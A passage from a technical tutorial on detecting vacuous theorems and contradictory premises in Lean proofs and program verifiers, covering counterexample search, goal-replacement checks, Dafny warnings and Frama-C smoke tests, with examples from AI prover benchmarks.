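A vacuous theorem has no counterexample because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. `broken` would therefore pass every counterexample test, whatever its conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use separate checkers for counterexamples and for contradictory hypotheses.

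A counterexample also doesn't show which part of the statement to repair. "Every whole number above 2 is odd" becomes true if one adds the hypothesis that the number is prime or changes the conclusion to "is at least 3".

### Random testing

The simplest way to look for a counterexample is to try many inputs. QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes wrote for Haskell in 2000, made this method popular. The user states a property that should hold for all inputs, and the tool tests it on random ones. In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues call this approach, known as property-based testing, a mainstay of functional programming.

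Lean's counterpart is the Plausible library, which provides a tactic of the same name. The library's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, has an example in which the tactic tests the false statement that two arrays of equal size are equal.

```
example (xs ys : Array Nat) : xs.size = ys.size → xs = ys := by
  plausible
```

The tactic finds two arrays with one entry each, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Its report has one line for the premise, which holds because both arrays have size 1, and one for the conclusion, which fails. According to Plausible's documentation, a reported counterexample comes with a proof that the statement is false.

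Plausible checks the premise for each sample before it checks the conclusion. Its documentation gives the example "for every n, if n is prime then n ≤ 100". The tool starts with small numbers and moves up. It discards 4, which is not prime, without counting it as a success or a failure. When it reaches 7, which is prime, it goes on to check whether 7 ≤ 100.

By default, Plausible tries 100 examples. If all of them pass, it acts like `admit`, which closes the goal without a proof, just as `sorry` does. The theorem is still unproved, but every example that passed also satisfied the premises, so any of them can go into a witness theorem for the kernel to check.

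The method works only if a program can check whether a sample satisfies the premises. A program can check "n is prime", but not the periodic-word premise that W(x + N) = W(x) for every integer x, because that would take infinitely many comparisons.

### When every sample fails the premises

lean-ja's *plausible*, a page in a Japanese guide to Lean, tests the statement "if a ≠ a, then a ≤ 1". No number differs from itself, so the tool discards every sample. It then gives up with a message that it failed 100 times to generate values that fulfil the preconditions. Here the premise is impossible, but the same message can appear when the premise is merely rare.

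Suppose a theorem is about integers a, b, c and d between −10 and 10 that add up to 40. Each variable has 21 possible values, so there are 21⁴ = 194,481 combinations, and only one adds up to 40, with all four numbers equal to 10. A tool that draws 100 combinations uniformly at random has about a 1 in 1,945 chance of finding it. It would need about 135,000 draws for a 50% chance.

If the required sum is 41 instead, no combination works, so all 100 samples are certain to fail. With a sum of 40, the chance that they all fail is 99.95%. A run in which every sample fails is therefore almost no evidence that the premises are unsatisfiable.

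In this example, a computer can quickly determine whether the premises are consistent by trying all 194,481 combinations. For the sum of 41, the search would prove that they are inconsistent, but only if the range is one of the premises. Without it, 11, 10, 10 and 10 would be a solution that the search never reaches. The counterexample checker of Ammanamanchi and colleagues enumerates small domains in this way, including the integers from −10 to 10. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables, and a fifth variable would bring it to 4,084,101.

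Plausible can report failed preconditions even when some samples satisfied them. *How to use `plausible`* (Ma, 2025) tests the true statement that if x and y have no common factor, then neither do x² and y. About 61% of pairs of large random numbers have no common factor, so the premise is easy to satisfy. The tool still gave up, although its log showed several samples that met the condition. The option that prints discarded values is therefore worth switching on. One can also replace the conclusion with `False`, as with Nitpick, so that the tool stops at the first sample that satisfies the premises and prints it.

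If random values rarely satisfy the premises, it is better to generate only values that do. For example, if a premise requires a list of ten different numbers to be in increasing order, a random arrangement satisfies it once in 3,628,800 attempts on average, but a generator that starts with one number and keeps adding positive amounts succeeds every time. Reservoir's *Specimen* describes a companion to Plausible that automatically derives such generators for inductive relations, which are conditions defined by a list of the ways to satisfy them.

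### Proving the negation

A prover can refute statements that no program can test by computation, including many about functions or real numbers. The pipeline behind *FormalMATH* removed 1.6% of its statements after an AI prover proved their negations. The pipeline constructed each negation by standard rules, such as changing "for every" to "there is".

One discarded statement was that the numbers above 1 with a certain property are exactly 6, 9 and 15. The prover refuted it by showing that 7 also has the property.

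The 1.6% is a share of all the statements that entered the pipeline. Only about a third of them reached the negation filter, so it removed roughly one in twenty of those it tested. Twelve reviewers with the skill of olympiad medallists then rejected 28% of the remaining statements. Some of the rejected statements were presumably true but different from the original problem, and a negation filter cannot catch those. It can also miss false statements. The FormalMath problem about the sets M and N, which truncated subtraction makes false, is in the published benchmark even though the number 2 is a counterexample.

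False statements in a benchmark make provers look weaker than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that were unprovable as written and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

### AI systems that look for counterexamples

Most AI provers are trained on true theorems and rarely on refuting false ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, created training problems by removing hypotheses from theorems that already had proofs. For example, the theorem that every prime number above 2 is odd becomes false if "above 2" is removed, because 2 is a counterexample, or if "prime" is removed, because 4 is. The counterexample must violate the removed hypothesis, since otherwise it would refute the original theorem.

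This procedure turned 321,929 theorems into 575,039 candidate problems. Some have no counterexample, because a theorem may hold without a hypothesis that its proof uses. For each problem, one model proposes a counterexample in ordinary language and another writes a Lean proof that it works. During training, the models also earn a smaller reward for proving that something violates the missing hypothesis.

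A counterexample to the shortened theorem is not evidence that the original premises are consistent. If one removes `x < 0` from `broken` and lets P x be "x > 5", x = 1 is a counterexample, but the original premises still contradict each other.

On 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained system solved 222 with one attempt each, while the best other model solved 127. Li and colleagues also tested it on about 3,000 unprovable translations of FormalMath problems. It refuted 174 with one attempt each and 313 with nine, leaving about nine in ten without a counterexample. Some translations may have been wrongly labeled unprovable, but a failed search by a system of this strength is weak evidence that a statement is true.

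Newer models can refute research-level statements. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, gave a model a simple set of Lean tools and 236 problems listed as open in a public collection of formal conjectures. The model solved eight and also found short disproofs of several statements that misstated the intended conjecture, including the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which lacked a hypothesis. The maintainers have since corrected most of these statements.

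An AI system doesn't always notice that it is trying to prove something false. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a project in which people and an AI agent wrote about 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of machine learning. Three false statements passed several rounds of the agent's own checks. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that was not monotone. The bound fails for a curve that starts at 0, rises to 1 and returns to 0, because a rectangle as high as the curve's starting point has zero area.

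The agent kept leaving `sorry` in these proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites. The researchers eventually recognised the problem by constructing explicit counterexamples. They recommend looking for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality before trying to prove it, and rechecking the statement whenever a `sorry` persists.

### Negating the theorem or only its conclusion

Refuting a theorem requires negating the whole statement, including its hypotheses. Negating only the conclusion produces a different statement, as the earlier example with n < 3 and 5 < n showed. The theorem is false exactly when it has a counterexample, and the next table shows that this is independent of whether the premises imply the negated conclusion.

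| Premises | Conclusion | Is there a counterexample? | Do the premises imply the negated conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 2 | n is even | yes, 3 | no, because of 4 |
| n > 2 | n = 1 | yes, 3 | yes |
| n < 3 and 5 < n | n is even | no | yes |

A proof that the premises imply the negation of the conclusion refutes the theorem only if there is also a witness, meaning a case that satisfies all the premises. Without a witness, the premises could be contradictory. They would then imply both the conclusion and its negation, and the theorem would be vacuously true.

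Moalla and colleagues instruct their model to put every hypothesis inside the negation. Leaving one outside is an easy mistake to make, and *Learning to Disprove* thanks a reader in its acknowledgements for pointing out an error in how it had formulated its counterexample target.

### Four primes with the sum 190

A published example shows how the two kinds of negation can lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that write Lean proofs and tests it on competition problems from the NuminaMath-LEAN collection. One of these problems, `number_theory_3098`, has the following premises.

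- p1, p2, p3 and p4 are prime numbers below 100.
- All four are different.
- Each of them is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 9.

The conclusion is that their sum is 190. The system began its proof sketch by stating that the theorem's premises are contradictory, because the sum must be 17, not 190. Breen and colleagues repeat this claim and praise the system for detecting the contradiction.

The premises are satisfiable. The only primes in the list are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and these four numbers meet every condition. Their sum is 17, so they are a counterexample to the theorem. The Lean version below groups the same premises to save space, and `Nodup` means that a list has no repeated entries.

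```
example : ∃ p1 p2 p3 p4 : ℕ,
    (∀ p ∈ [p1, p2, p3, p4],
      p.Prime ∧ p < 100 ∧ p ∈ [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9]) ∧
    [p1, p2, p3, p4].Nodup ∧
    p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 ≠ 190 := by
  refine ⟨2, 3, 5, 7, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩ <;> norm_num
```

Breen and colleagues kept the premises, changed the conclusion to "the sum is not 190", and had the system prove the new theorem. They concluded that the original theorem is unprovable. That is true, but their proof doesn't establish it, because if the premises were contradictory, both theorems would be provable by explosion. They also needed to show that the premises can be satisfied, which the witness 2, 3, 5, 7 does.

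Random testing could easily have supported the wrong diagnosis that the premises are unsatisfiable. Only the 24 orderings of the four primes satisfy them, out of 100 million ways to choose four numbers below 100, so a random choice succeeds about once in 4.2 million attempts. An exhaustive search from 0 to 10 checks only 14,641 combinations and finds all 24 solutions.

The number 190 is probably correct too. The list of digits suggests that the original problem was to find four two-digit primes that use each of the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 once between them. No two-digit prime ends in 2, 4, 5 or 6, so those must be the tens digits, and the sum is 10 · (2 + 4 + 5 + 6) + (1 + 3 + 7 + 9) = 190. One solution is 23, 47, 59 and 61. If this is the source, the translator applied the condition on the digits to the primes themselves, and the premises need correcting even though they are consistent.

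### What each outcome establishes

The table below applies to a theorem of the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)". It assumes that a proof checker has confirmed every positive result and that the environment contains no inconsistent axioms.

| Outcome | The premises | The theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Premises refuted: a proof of `False` from H | inconsistent | true, but vacuous |
| Witness found: an x with H(x) | satisfiable | undecided, but not vacuous |
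| Counterexample found: an x with H(x) and not C(x) | satisfiable | false |
| Proof that H implies not-C | undecided | false if H has a witness, vacuous if it has none |
| Nothing found, or every sample discarded | undecided | undecided |

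## Inspecting a finished proof for contradictory premises

A finished proof can reveal contradictory hypotheses that earlier checks missed. An automatic search for `False` can miss the contradiction, and a search for counterexamples will find nothing because a vacuous theorem has none. But an AI prover accepts any proof that passes the checker, and deriving `False` from conflicting hypotheses may be easier than proving the conclusion. If the prover does this, its proof contains the contradiction.

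The contradiction is easy to spot in the model-generated proof of the periodic-word problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print. The proof derives `False`, then applies `exfalso` under the comment "Conclude anything from False", and never mentions the ubiquitous words that the theorem is about. Few proofs show the contradiction this clearly, and nobody can read thousands of them, so a mechanical test is useful.

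### Replacing the goal

Anna Mei and Michael Douglas describe such a test in *Beyond LLM Judge*. The test replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, an opaque proposition (one whose definition Lean does not unfold), and recompiles the same proof. Here is the test applied to `broken`.

```
opaque VacQ : Prop

example (P : Int → Prop) (x : Int)
    (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : VacQ := by
  exfalso
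  omega
```

The proof still passes with `VacQ` as the conclusion, so it is goal-independent, meaning it doesn't depend on which conclusion is being proved. Because Lean has no facts about `VacQ` for the proof to use, the same proof would work for any other proposition, including `False`. A proof of `False` from the hypotheses shows that they contradict each other.

```
example (H : Prop) (indep : ∀ Q : Prop, H → Q) : ¬H :=
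  indep False
```

Mei and Douglas call contradictory hypotheses the most likely cause of a pass. An unfinished proof or an inconsistent axiom can also cause one, but `#print axioms` reveals both. If the command lists only standard axioms for the recompiled proof, the hypotheses are inconsistent. The inconsistency may be intentional, as in a theorem meant to end in `False`.

Che and colleagues' tool does nearly the same thing. To test a theorem for vacuity, it first replays the original proof with `False` as the goal, then runs its nine automatic provers. The replay can succeed when all nine provers fail, because the original proof may contain an idea that none of them would find.

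### The zeros of the Fresnel integral

Mei and Douglas are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. The formula that prompted the vacuity check concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to a complex number z = x + iy.

According to the DLMF page *Zeros*, C has infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant, where x and y are both positive. The page orders them by increasing absolute value, and formula 7.13.5 approximates x and y for the n-th zero when n is large. The Lean version has these premises.

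```
(z : ℕ → ℂ)
(hzero : ∀ n, cfresnelC (z n) = 0)
(hquad : ∀ n, 0 < (z n).re ∧ 0 < (z n).im)
(hmono : StrictMono (fun n => (z n).re))
(hall  : ∀ w : ℂ, cfresnelC w = 0 → 0 < w.re → 0 < w.im →
           ∃ n, z n = w)
```

`hzero` and `hquad` state that z is a list of zeros in the first quadrant, and `hall` states that the list is complete. `hmono` orders the list by real part, but the source orders it by absolute value. The change looks harmless because the five zeros in the source's table come in the same order either way. *Table Errata*, by Henry Fettis and James Caslin, gives the same five values.

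| n | Zero of C | Its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.744 + 0.306i | 0.306 + 1.744i |
| 2 | 2.651 + 0.253i | 0.253 + 2.651i |
| 3 | 3.320 + 0.224i | 0.224 + 3.320i |
| 4 | 3.876 + 0.205i | 0.205 + 3.876i |
| 5 | 4.361 + 0.191i | 0.191 + 4.361i |

The mirror images in the last column are also zeros. DLMF's *Symmetry* gives the identity C(iz) = iC(z), so multiplying a zero by i produces another zero. C is real on the real line, so the conjugate of a zero is also a zero. Therefore, if x + iy is a zero in the first quadrant, then so is i(x − iy) = y + ix.

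By `hall`, the zero 1.744 + 0.306i is somewhere in the list, say at `z k`. By `hmono`, any zero with a smaller real part must come before `z k`, where there are only k places. The real parts of the mirror images are 0.306, 0.253, 0.224 and so on, tending to 0, so infinitely many zeros would have to fit into those k places, which is impossible. The contradiction needs only `hall` and `hmono`.

`omega` and `simp` cannot find this contradiction because deriving it requires the theorem that C has infinitely many zeros near the real axis.

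Restoring the source's order would not by itself repair the statement. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a list that contains both cannot be strictly increasing in absolute value. If the translator allowed ties, the premises could hold, but the conclusion would be false. The conclusion requires the real parts to grow roughly like √(4n − 1), but the real parts of the mirror images shrink to 0. The source evidently means only the zero with x > y from each pair, and a faithful translation has to add that condition to `hquad` and `hall`.

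Of the checks that Mei and Douglas tried, only the vacuity check flagged the faulty version. The proof compiled, and their own semantic checks rated the statement faithful, both when a language model compared the Lean code directly with the source and when a judge compared an English back-translation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 also accepted it as stand-alone judges, as did LeanScorer, which grades a statement part by part, and FormalAlign, a model trained to compare formal and informal statements. Since this theorem prompted the vacuity check, flagging it is not an independent test of that check.

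### Flags and false alarms

The vacuity check combines goal replacement with simpler tests, such as whether the goal can be proved immediately with `simp` or with `rfl`, which proves equations that hold by definition. Mei and Douglas ran it on three existing collections: Beyond Compilation (graduate-level problems), ProofNet (undergraduate problems), and RLM25 (statements from six research projects). Experts then reviewed the flagged statements that the collections treat as correct.

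| Collection | Flags | Already labelled incorrect | Defects found on review | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation | 23 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| ProofNet | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| RLM25 | 12 | no labels | 4 | 8 |

More than half of the 39 flags were false alarms, but this figure doesn't give the error rate of goal replacement. ProofNet and Beyond Compilation came without completed proofs, so only the simpler tests ran on them. For RLM25, Mei and Douglas do not break the flags down by test. They connect the false alarms with routine proofs and with identities that hold by definition.

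Flags on statements already labelled incorrect are also weak evidence for the simpler tests, because 30% of the Beyond Compilation statements and 56% of the ProofNet statements in the experiment had that label, often for reasons unrelated to vacuity.

Mei and Douglas also planted impossible hypotheses in 20 statements from their own library. The vacuity check flagged none of them, probably because the altered statements had no finished proofs to recompile. Back-translation flagged all 20, and every rival method flagged at least 18. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which checks proofs about models of games, also ran a separate audit of theorem statements, which flagged all six vacuous theorems that the experimenters had injected. Planted contradictions seem easier to detect than accidental ones, so good results on them don't show that a method would catch a case like the Fresnel zeros.

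Goal replacement is still worth running wherever a proof exists, because it needs no language model. On 1,539 statements, back-translation cost about $100 in model fees, a numerical check cost about $314, and the vacuity check cost nothing.

### Ordinary proofs by contradiction

A proof can derive `False` without anything being wrong with its theorem.

```
theorem big (n : Nat) (h : n + n > 10) : n > 5 := by
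  by_contra hn
  omega
```

The command `by_contra hn` assumes the negation of the conclusion, here "n is not greater than 5", and names it `hn`. `omega` then derives `False` from `h` and `hn` together, which refutes `hn` and so proves the conclusion. The hypothesis `h` is satisfiable, for example by n = 6.

Goal replacement handles this correctly. If the conclusion is `VacQ`, then `hn` becomes "not `VacQ`", which `omega` cannot use, so it fails. If the hypotheses were n < 3 and 5 < n instead, the same two commands would pass with any conclusion, because `omega` would not need `hn`. The proof text is the same in both cases, so reading it without the hypotheses would not reveal the difference.

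Proofs by cases also use contradictions to dispose of a case that cannot occur.

```
theorem has_pred (n : Nat) (h : n ≠ 0) : ∃ m, n = m + 1 := by
  cases n with
  | zero => exact (h rfl).elim
  | succ m => exact ⟨m, rfl⟩
```

In the first case n is 0, so `h` becomes 0 ≠ 0 and the case closes by explosion. The second case has to supply a number m, which fails when the conclusion is `VacQ`. The whole recompiled proof then fails, so the check does not flag the theorem.

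### Words, length and unused hypotheses

The word `exfalso` is a poor guide for a reviewer who has no mechanical test for contradictory premises. Proofs with consistent premises use it for impossible cases, and vacuous proofs can work without it. For example, the proof of `foo` used `absurd`, and the rejected statement from *DeepSeek-Prover* was proved with `simpa using h₀ 1`. A call to `omega` doesn't indicate contradictory premises either, because `omega` negates the goal and derives `False` whenever it runs.

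A suspiciously short proof is a good reason to look again, but contradictory premises are only one possible explanation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions. The proof revealed that the formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind, which nobody had noticed before. Goal replacement would not normally flag such a theorem, because its proof establishes a real conclusion, though the wrong one.

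Theorems with empty conclusions also have short proofs. Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, when it translated algebra problems badly, tended to write `True` as the conclusion, while GPT-5 and Goedel tended to write existence claims with no condition on the object. Other proofs are short because the theorem is easy. In Che and colleagues' example file, `score x` is defined as `clamp 0 100 x`, so `rfl` proves that the two are equal. Conversely, a vacuous theorem can have a long proof. For example, deriving the contradiction about the Fresnel zeros takes a good deal of complex analysis.

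A trivially true step in the middle of a proof is not evidence that the theorem is vacuous. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) audits a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A critic had noticed that one condition in the proof is true by construction, and inferred that the theorem was void. The audit confirms that the condition is always true but rejects the critic's conclusion. The final theorem is Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis with no premises, so it has no hypotheses that could conflict. Because the condition always holds, whatever follows from it is proved.

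Unused hypotheses are another weak sign. In tests by Che and colleagues, checking for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses flagged 47 statements as unfaithful to their sources, two of them wrongly. Checking for removable hypotheses as well added 38 flags, eight of them wrong. So 79% of the added flags were correct, but about 60% of all statements in the sample were unfaithful.

Sometimes a hypothesis is unused because Lean assigns values to functions where they are undefined on paper. For the gamma function Γ, the DLMF states that Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs) when s is not an integer. Mei and Douglas keep this condition in their Lean version under the name `_hs`, where the underscore suppresses Lean's warning that it is unused. The proof doesn't need the condition because both sides are 0 in Lean when s is an integer. On the right, sin(πs) is 0, and Lean defines division by 0 as 0. On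 the left, one of the two factors is undefined on paper, and Mathlib gives it the value 0. The translation is faithful even though the hypothesis is redundant.

When hypotheses conflict, the unused ones are often not the cause of the conflict, because the proof derives `False` from the conflicting hypotheses and does not use the rest. In the periodic-word problem, the unused hypothesis, `hW`, is correct, and the argument about the Fresnel zeros does not need `hzero` or `hquad`. A reviewer should therefore be most suspicious when a proof does not use the hypotheses that describe the object the theorem is about.

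### Vacuous theorems that the check misses

A single command can make goal replacement fail on a vacuous theorem. The FormalMath problem about divisor sums has a hypothesis that implies 0 = 1 at n = 0. Here it is, with a proof that exploits this contradiction.

```
theorem divisor_sum (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  intro n
  have h0 := ha 0
  simp at h0
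```

The last two lines derive the contradiction, so they would prove any goal. But `intro n` works only on a goal that begins with "for every" or "if". `VacQ` begins with neither, so the recompiled proof fails at its first command and the check misses the contradiction. Moving `n` in front of the colon, among the variables, and replacing only `n ∣ a n` with `VacQ` fixes this.

Other proofs split the conclusion before they use the contradiction. If the conclusion is "A and B", a proof may begin with `constructor`, which creates separate goals for A and B, and then derive `False` twice. `constructor` fails on `VacQ`, so a more thorough check would replace each of the smaller goals in turn. It would also have to confirm that the contradiction uses only the theorem's own hypotheses, or it would flag harmless cases such as n = 0 in `has_pred`.

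No such refinement helps if the proof never uses the contradiction.

```
theorem small (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : n < 4 :=
  Nat.lt_trans h1 (by decide)
```

The hypotheses conflict, so the theorem is vacuous. Its proof is still a valid argument from n < 3 to n < 4 that doesn't use `h2`, and it fails if the goal is replaced with `VacQ`. A direct search for a proof of `False` from the hypotheses would succeed immediately, so that search is worth running even when a finished proof depends on its goal. Noticing that `h2` is unused helps here, because the same proof works without it and the resulting theorem covers n = 0, 1 and 2.

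## Impossible preconditions in verified programs

Program verifiers have the same problem as theorem provers, because they prove that code meets a specification that somebody has to write. A function's specification usually combines a precondition with a postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes. Tony Hoare introduced this style of reasoning in 1969. The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is valid, but {x > 0} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is not, because x could start at 7.

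The triple {false} C {Q} is valid for every program C and every postcondition Q. A triple {P} C {Q} is invalid only if C can start in a state that satisfies P and finish in a state that violates Q. No state satisfies `false`, so {false} C {Q} has no counterexample. A Lean proof of this uses no information about C or Q.

```
example {State : Type} (C : State → State → Prop)
    (Q : State → Prop) :
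    ∀ s s', False → C s s' → Q s' :=
  fun _ _ h _ => h.elim
```

Here `C s s'` means that running C from state s can end in state s'. A stricter kind of triple also requires C to finish from every state that satisfies the precondition, but no state satisfies `false`, so with that precondition C never has to finish.

### An empty list that contains x

The next example is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The expression `|s|` is the length of the list `s`, and the first precondition was meant to be `|s| != 0`.

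```
method IndexOf(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires |s| == 0
  requires x in s
  ensures 0 <= i < |s| && s[i] == x
{
  i := -1;
}
```

The postcondition requires the method to return a position in the list s at which x occurs. The body always returns −1, which is never such a position. Verification still succeeds because the preconditions require s to be empty and also to contain x, and the verifier can prove anything from this contradiction, including that −1 is a position in s.

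No caller can satisfy the precondition of `IndexOf`, which requires the list to be empty and to contain the element being sought. Dafny checks each method separately. At each call, it must prove the called method's precondition and may then assume its postcondition. The call `IndexOf([4, 5], 5)` fails because the list is not empty, and `IndexOf([], 5)` fails because 5 is not in the list. A call could pass only where the verifier's assumptions already contradict each other. A short test method with one typical call is therefore worth writing, because it checks that the precondition can be satisfied, as a witness does for a theorem's hypotheses.

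Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues (2024), in *No Smoke without Fire*, point out that this safeguard is missing for functions that nothing else in the verified program calls. This is often true of a library's public functions. If unverified code calls the compiled `IndexOf`, nobody has proved the precondition, and the caller receives −1.

### Other sources of contradiction

An `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof from that line on. After `x := 0; assume x > 0;` every assertion passes, even a false one. The statement acts like a precondition in the middle of the code, except that no caller has to prove it. It also has legitimate uses, such as one in AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, a guide to the verifier for the SPARK subset of Ada. In that example, a procedure adds 1 to a clock counter, and the programmer assumes that the counter is below its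 maximum because the device never runs long enough to reach it. AdaCore advises keeping such assumptions small and inspecting them carefully.

Failed checks can also turn into assumptions. If a SPARK program asserts the same unprovable property twice in a row, GNATprove reports only the first assertion, because a run that violates it stops there. If a reviewer wrongly marks that report as a false alarm, later failures on the same run can stay hidden. If the property can never hold, every check after it passes.

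Contracts for functions without a body are another risk, since the verifier has no code to check them against. In an example slightly adapted from Dafny (2023), the search function has no body yet.

```
method Search(list: seq<int>, wanted: int, lo: int, hi: int)
    returns (pos: int)
  requires lo < |list| && hi < |list|
  ensures lo < pos < hi
```

A caller passes the list [42, 43] with `lo` 0 and `hi` 1. The postcondition requires `pos` to be an integer strictly between 0 and 1. No such integer exists, so the caller can prove any claim about the result. The same contract is satisfiable with a longer list, `lo` 0 and `hi` 5, so a reviewer thinking of a typical call may well approve it.

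In Blanchard and colleagues, the contract for the C function `incr` contradicts itself at every call, because it specifies that the function adds 1 to the number stored at an address and changes nothing in memory. The calling program sets x to 0, calls `incr` on it and returns x, and the verifier proves that the program returns 42.

Verifiers also depend on axioms about memory and library functions, which often come with the tool. Blanchard and colleagues found soundness bugs in the logic library of their own verifier, Frama-C/WP. They then replaced most of its axioms with lemmas or constructions that have proofs.

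A loop invariant is a condition that must hold each time the loop begins another round. The verifier proves that it holds on entry and that each round preserves it, and assumes it both inside the loop and after it. An impossible loop invariant is easier to notice than an impossible precondition, because the verifier reports an error at the entry. But all the checks inside and after the loop pass, so anyone who judges progress by counting errors will think the program is nearly finished. Impossible invariants on data types are harder to notice. If no object can satisfy the invariant of its type, every method that takes such an object has an impossible precondition, even when the method's own contract looks ordinary.

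For a system that keeps running, such as a network protocol, the specification describes the allowed starting states, and a theorem covers every state that the system can reach from them. If this description is contradictory, the system can reach no states and the theorem is vacuous. Certora, whose verifier checks smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), gives an example of a rule that first requires address 0 to have a balance of 0. A condition in the contract makes this balance query abort every time, so no starting state is left.

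### Smoke tests

To find such faults, a verifier can run what developers call a smoke test, inserting the assertion `false` at selected points in a program and trying to prove it. A proof shows that no run permitted by the specification reaches that point. At the start of a function, the test is the usual search for a proof of `False` from the preconditions. At later points, it also covers everything the verifier has assumed along the way.

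Frama-C/WP, which verifies C programs, generates these tests when run with the option `-wp-smoke-tests`. In the following function, adapted from an example by Blanchard and colleagues, `\valid(p)` means the program may safely use the address p.

```
/*@ requires \valid(p);
    ensures \result == *p; */
int load(int *p) {
  if (p == 0) return -1;
  return *p;
}
```

The precondition is satisfiable, so the test at the start of the function finds no contradiction. But `p == 0` is true only for the null address, which is not valid, so the test inside the `if` branch shows that `return -1` can never run. The programmer may have wanted the function to handle null addresses. If so, the precondition is too strong.

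Blanchard and colleagues place tests only where something new can go wrong, such as at the start of functions and loops, in each branch, and after each call. Testing every line would be wasteful, because an assignment can't make the next line unreachable. The verifier must also try to prove each inserted `false` but not assume it afterward, as it would an ordinary assertion, because assuming `false` would make every later check vacuous.

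The French company Thales used these tests to verify a JavaCard virtual machine, the software that runs programs on smart cards. The project has over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C/WP generated 2,350 smoke tests and proved `false` at 37 of them, all in code that was unreachable under the project's assumptions. None of the 363 tests on preconditions found a contradiction. The tests added about 20 minutes to a proof run of more than four hours.

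When a prover stops without an answer on a smoke test, the tool counts the test as passed, so a clean result depends on how long the prover runs. In the Thales project, the external solver Alt-Ergo proved `false` at six points with a limit of two seconds per test, but at only one of them with a limit of one second. Limits of three, five and ten seconds revealed nothing more. Blanchard and colleagues chose the word "test" because of this incompleteness.

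With the option `--proof-warnings=on`, GNATprove also checks for preconditions, postconditions and `Assume` statements that are always false, and for unreachable branches. These checks are off by default because each one requires a prover call that takes about a second. AdaCore also recommends them as protection against errors in GNATprove itself, since an inconsistency in the tool's own assumptions would make reachable code appear unreachable.

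### Dafny's warnings

Dafny can detect contradictory assumptions from the proofs it has already found, without separately trying to prove `false`. To prove a goal, it gives an SMT solver the assumptions and the negation of the goal. If the solver finds that these cannot all be true, it can return an unsat core, the list of statements it used. If the negated goal isn't in the core, the assumptions are contradictory by themselves. With the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, Dafny then warns that it proved the goal from contradictory assumptions. It reports this warning for the caller of `Search`, which it accepts without a warning by default.

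This check resembles replacing the goal of a finished Lean proof, and it can miss the same cases. For a method with the same premises and conclusion as the theorem `small`, the solver may derive its contradiction from n < 3 and the negated goal n ≥ 4. The core then contains the goal, so Dafny prints no warning. Minimizing the core wouldn't help, because the contradiction needs both statements.

*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) evaluates the feature on four bodies of Dafny code: two Amazon cryptography libraries, Dafny's standard library and a private project. Tomb and Joshi also turned on a related warning about redundant assumptions, which accounts for most of the 707 warnings. Adding up their categories for contradictory assumptions across the four projects gives the following counts.

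| Cause of the contradiction | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent axioms in Dafny itself | 69 |
| Specification or proof code for impossible cases | 40 |
| Intended proofs by contradiction | 31 |
| `assume false`, used to skip a difficult proof | 17 |
| Run-time tests of facts already proved | 9 |
| Unreachable program code | 2 |

The 69 warnings at the top all came from one library and were all caused by an inconsistency in Dafny's background axioms about newly created objects in memory. Nobody had known about the inconsistency before this experiment, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it. It was the most serious fault Tomb and Joshi found, and no review of the library's own specification could have revealed it.

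When a proof by contradiction is intentional, a programmer can mark the assertion with `{:contradiction}` to suppress Dafny's warning. Frama-C/WP users can similarly mark intentionally unreachable code.

Tomb and Joshi compared Dafny's warnings with the smoke tests in Boogie, the simpler language into which Dafny translates programs before verifying them. The comparison worked on only one project, because Boogie's tests failed on many of the others. On that project, the smoke tests produced 2,897 warnings and Dafny's analysis produced 78, including those about redundancy. The smoke tests also took longer, about 11,000 seconds against 8,400. They did not necessarily find more faults. Dafny's translation puts some assertions in places no run can reach, and Tomb and Joshi did not classify the 2,897 warnings, which refer to the translated code, not the programmer's.

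Tracking the cores makes verification slower and less stable. Dafny's developers estimated the extra time at about 30%, and in later measurements total verification time rose by 20% to 73%. A few very hard proofs cause most of the increase, since the median time per proof changed by no more than 6%. When Tomb and Joshi repeated the verification five times with random variations, tracking raised the number of failed proofs from 18 to 85 in the private project and from 13 to 42 in the standard library.

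### Looking for a run that reaches the assertion

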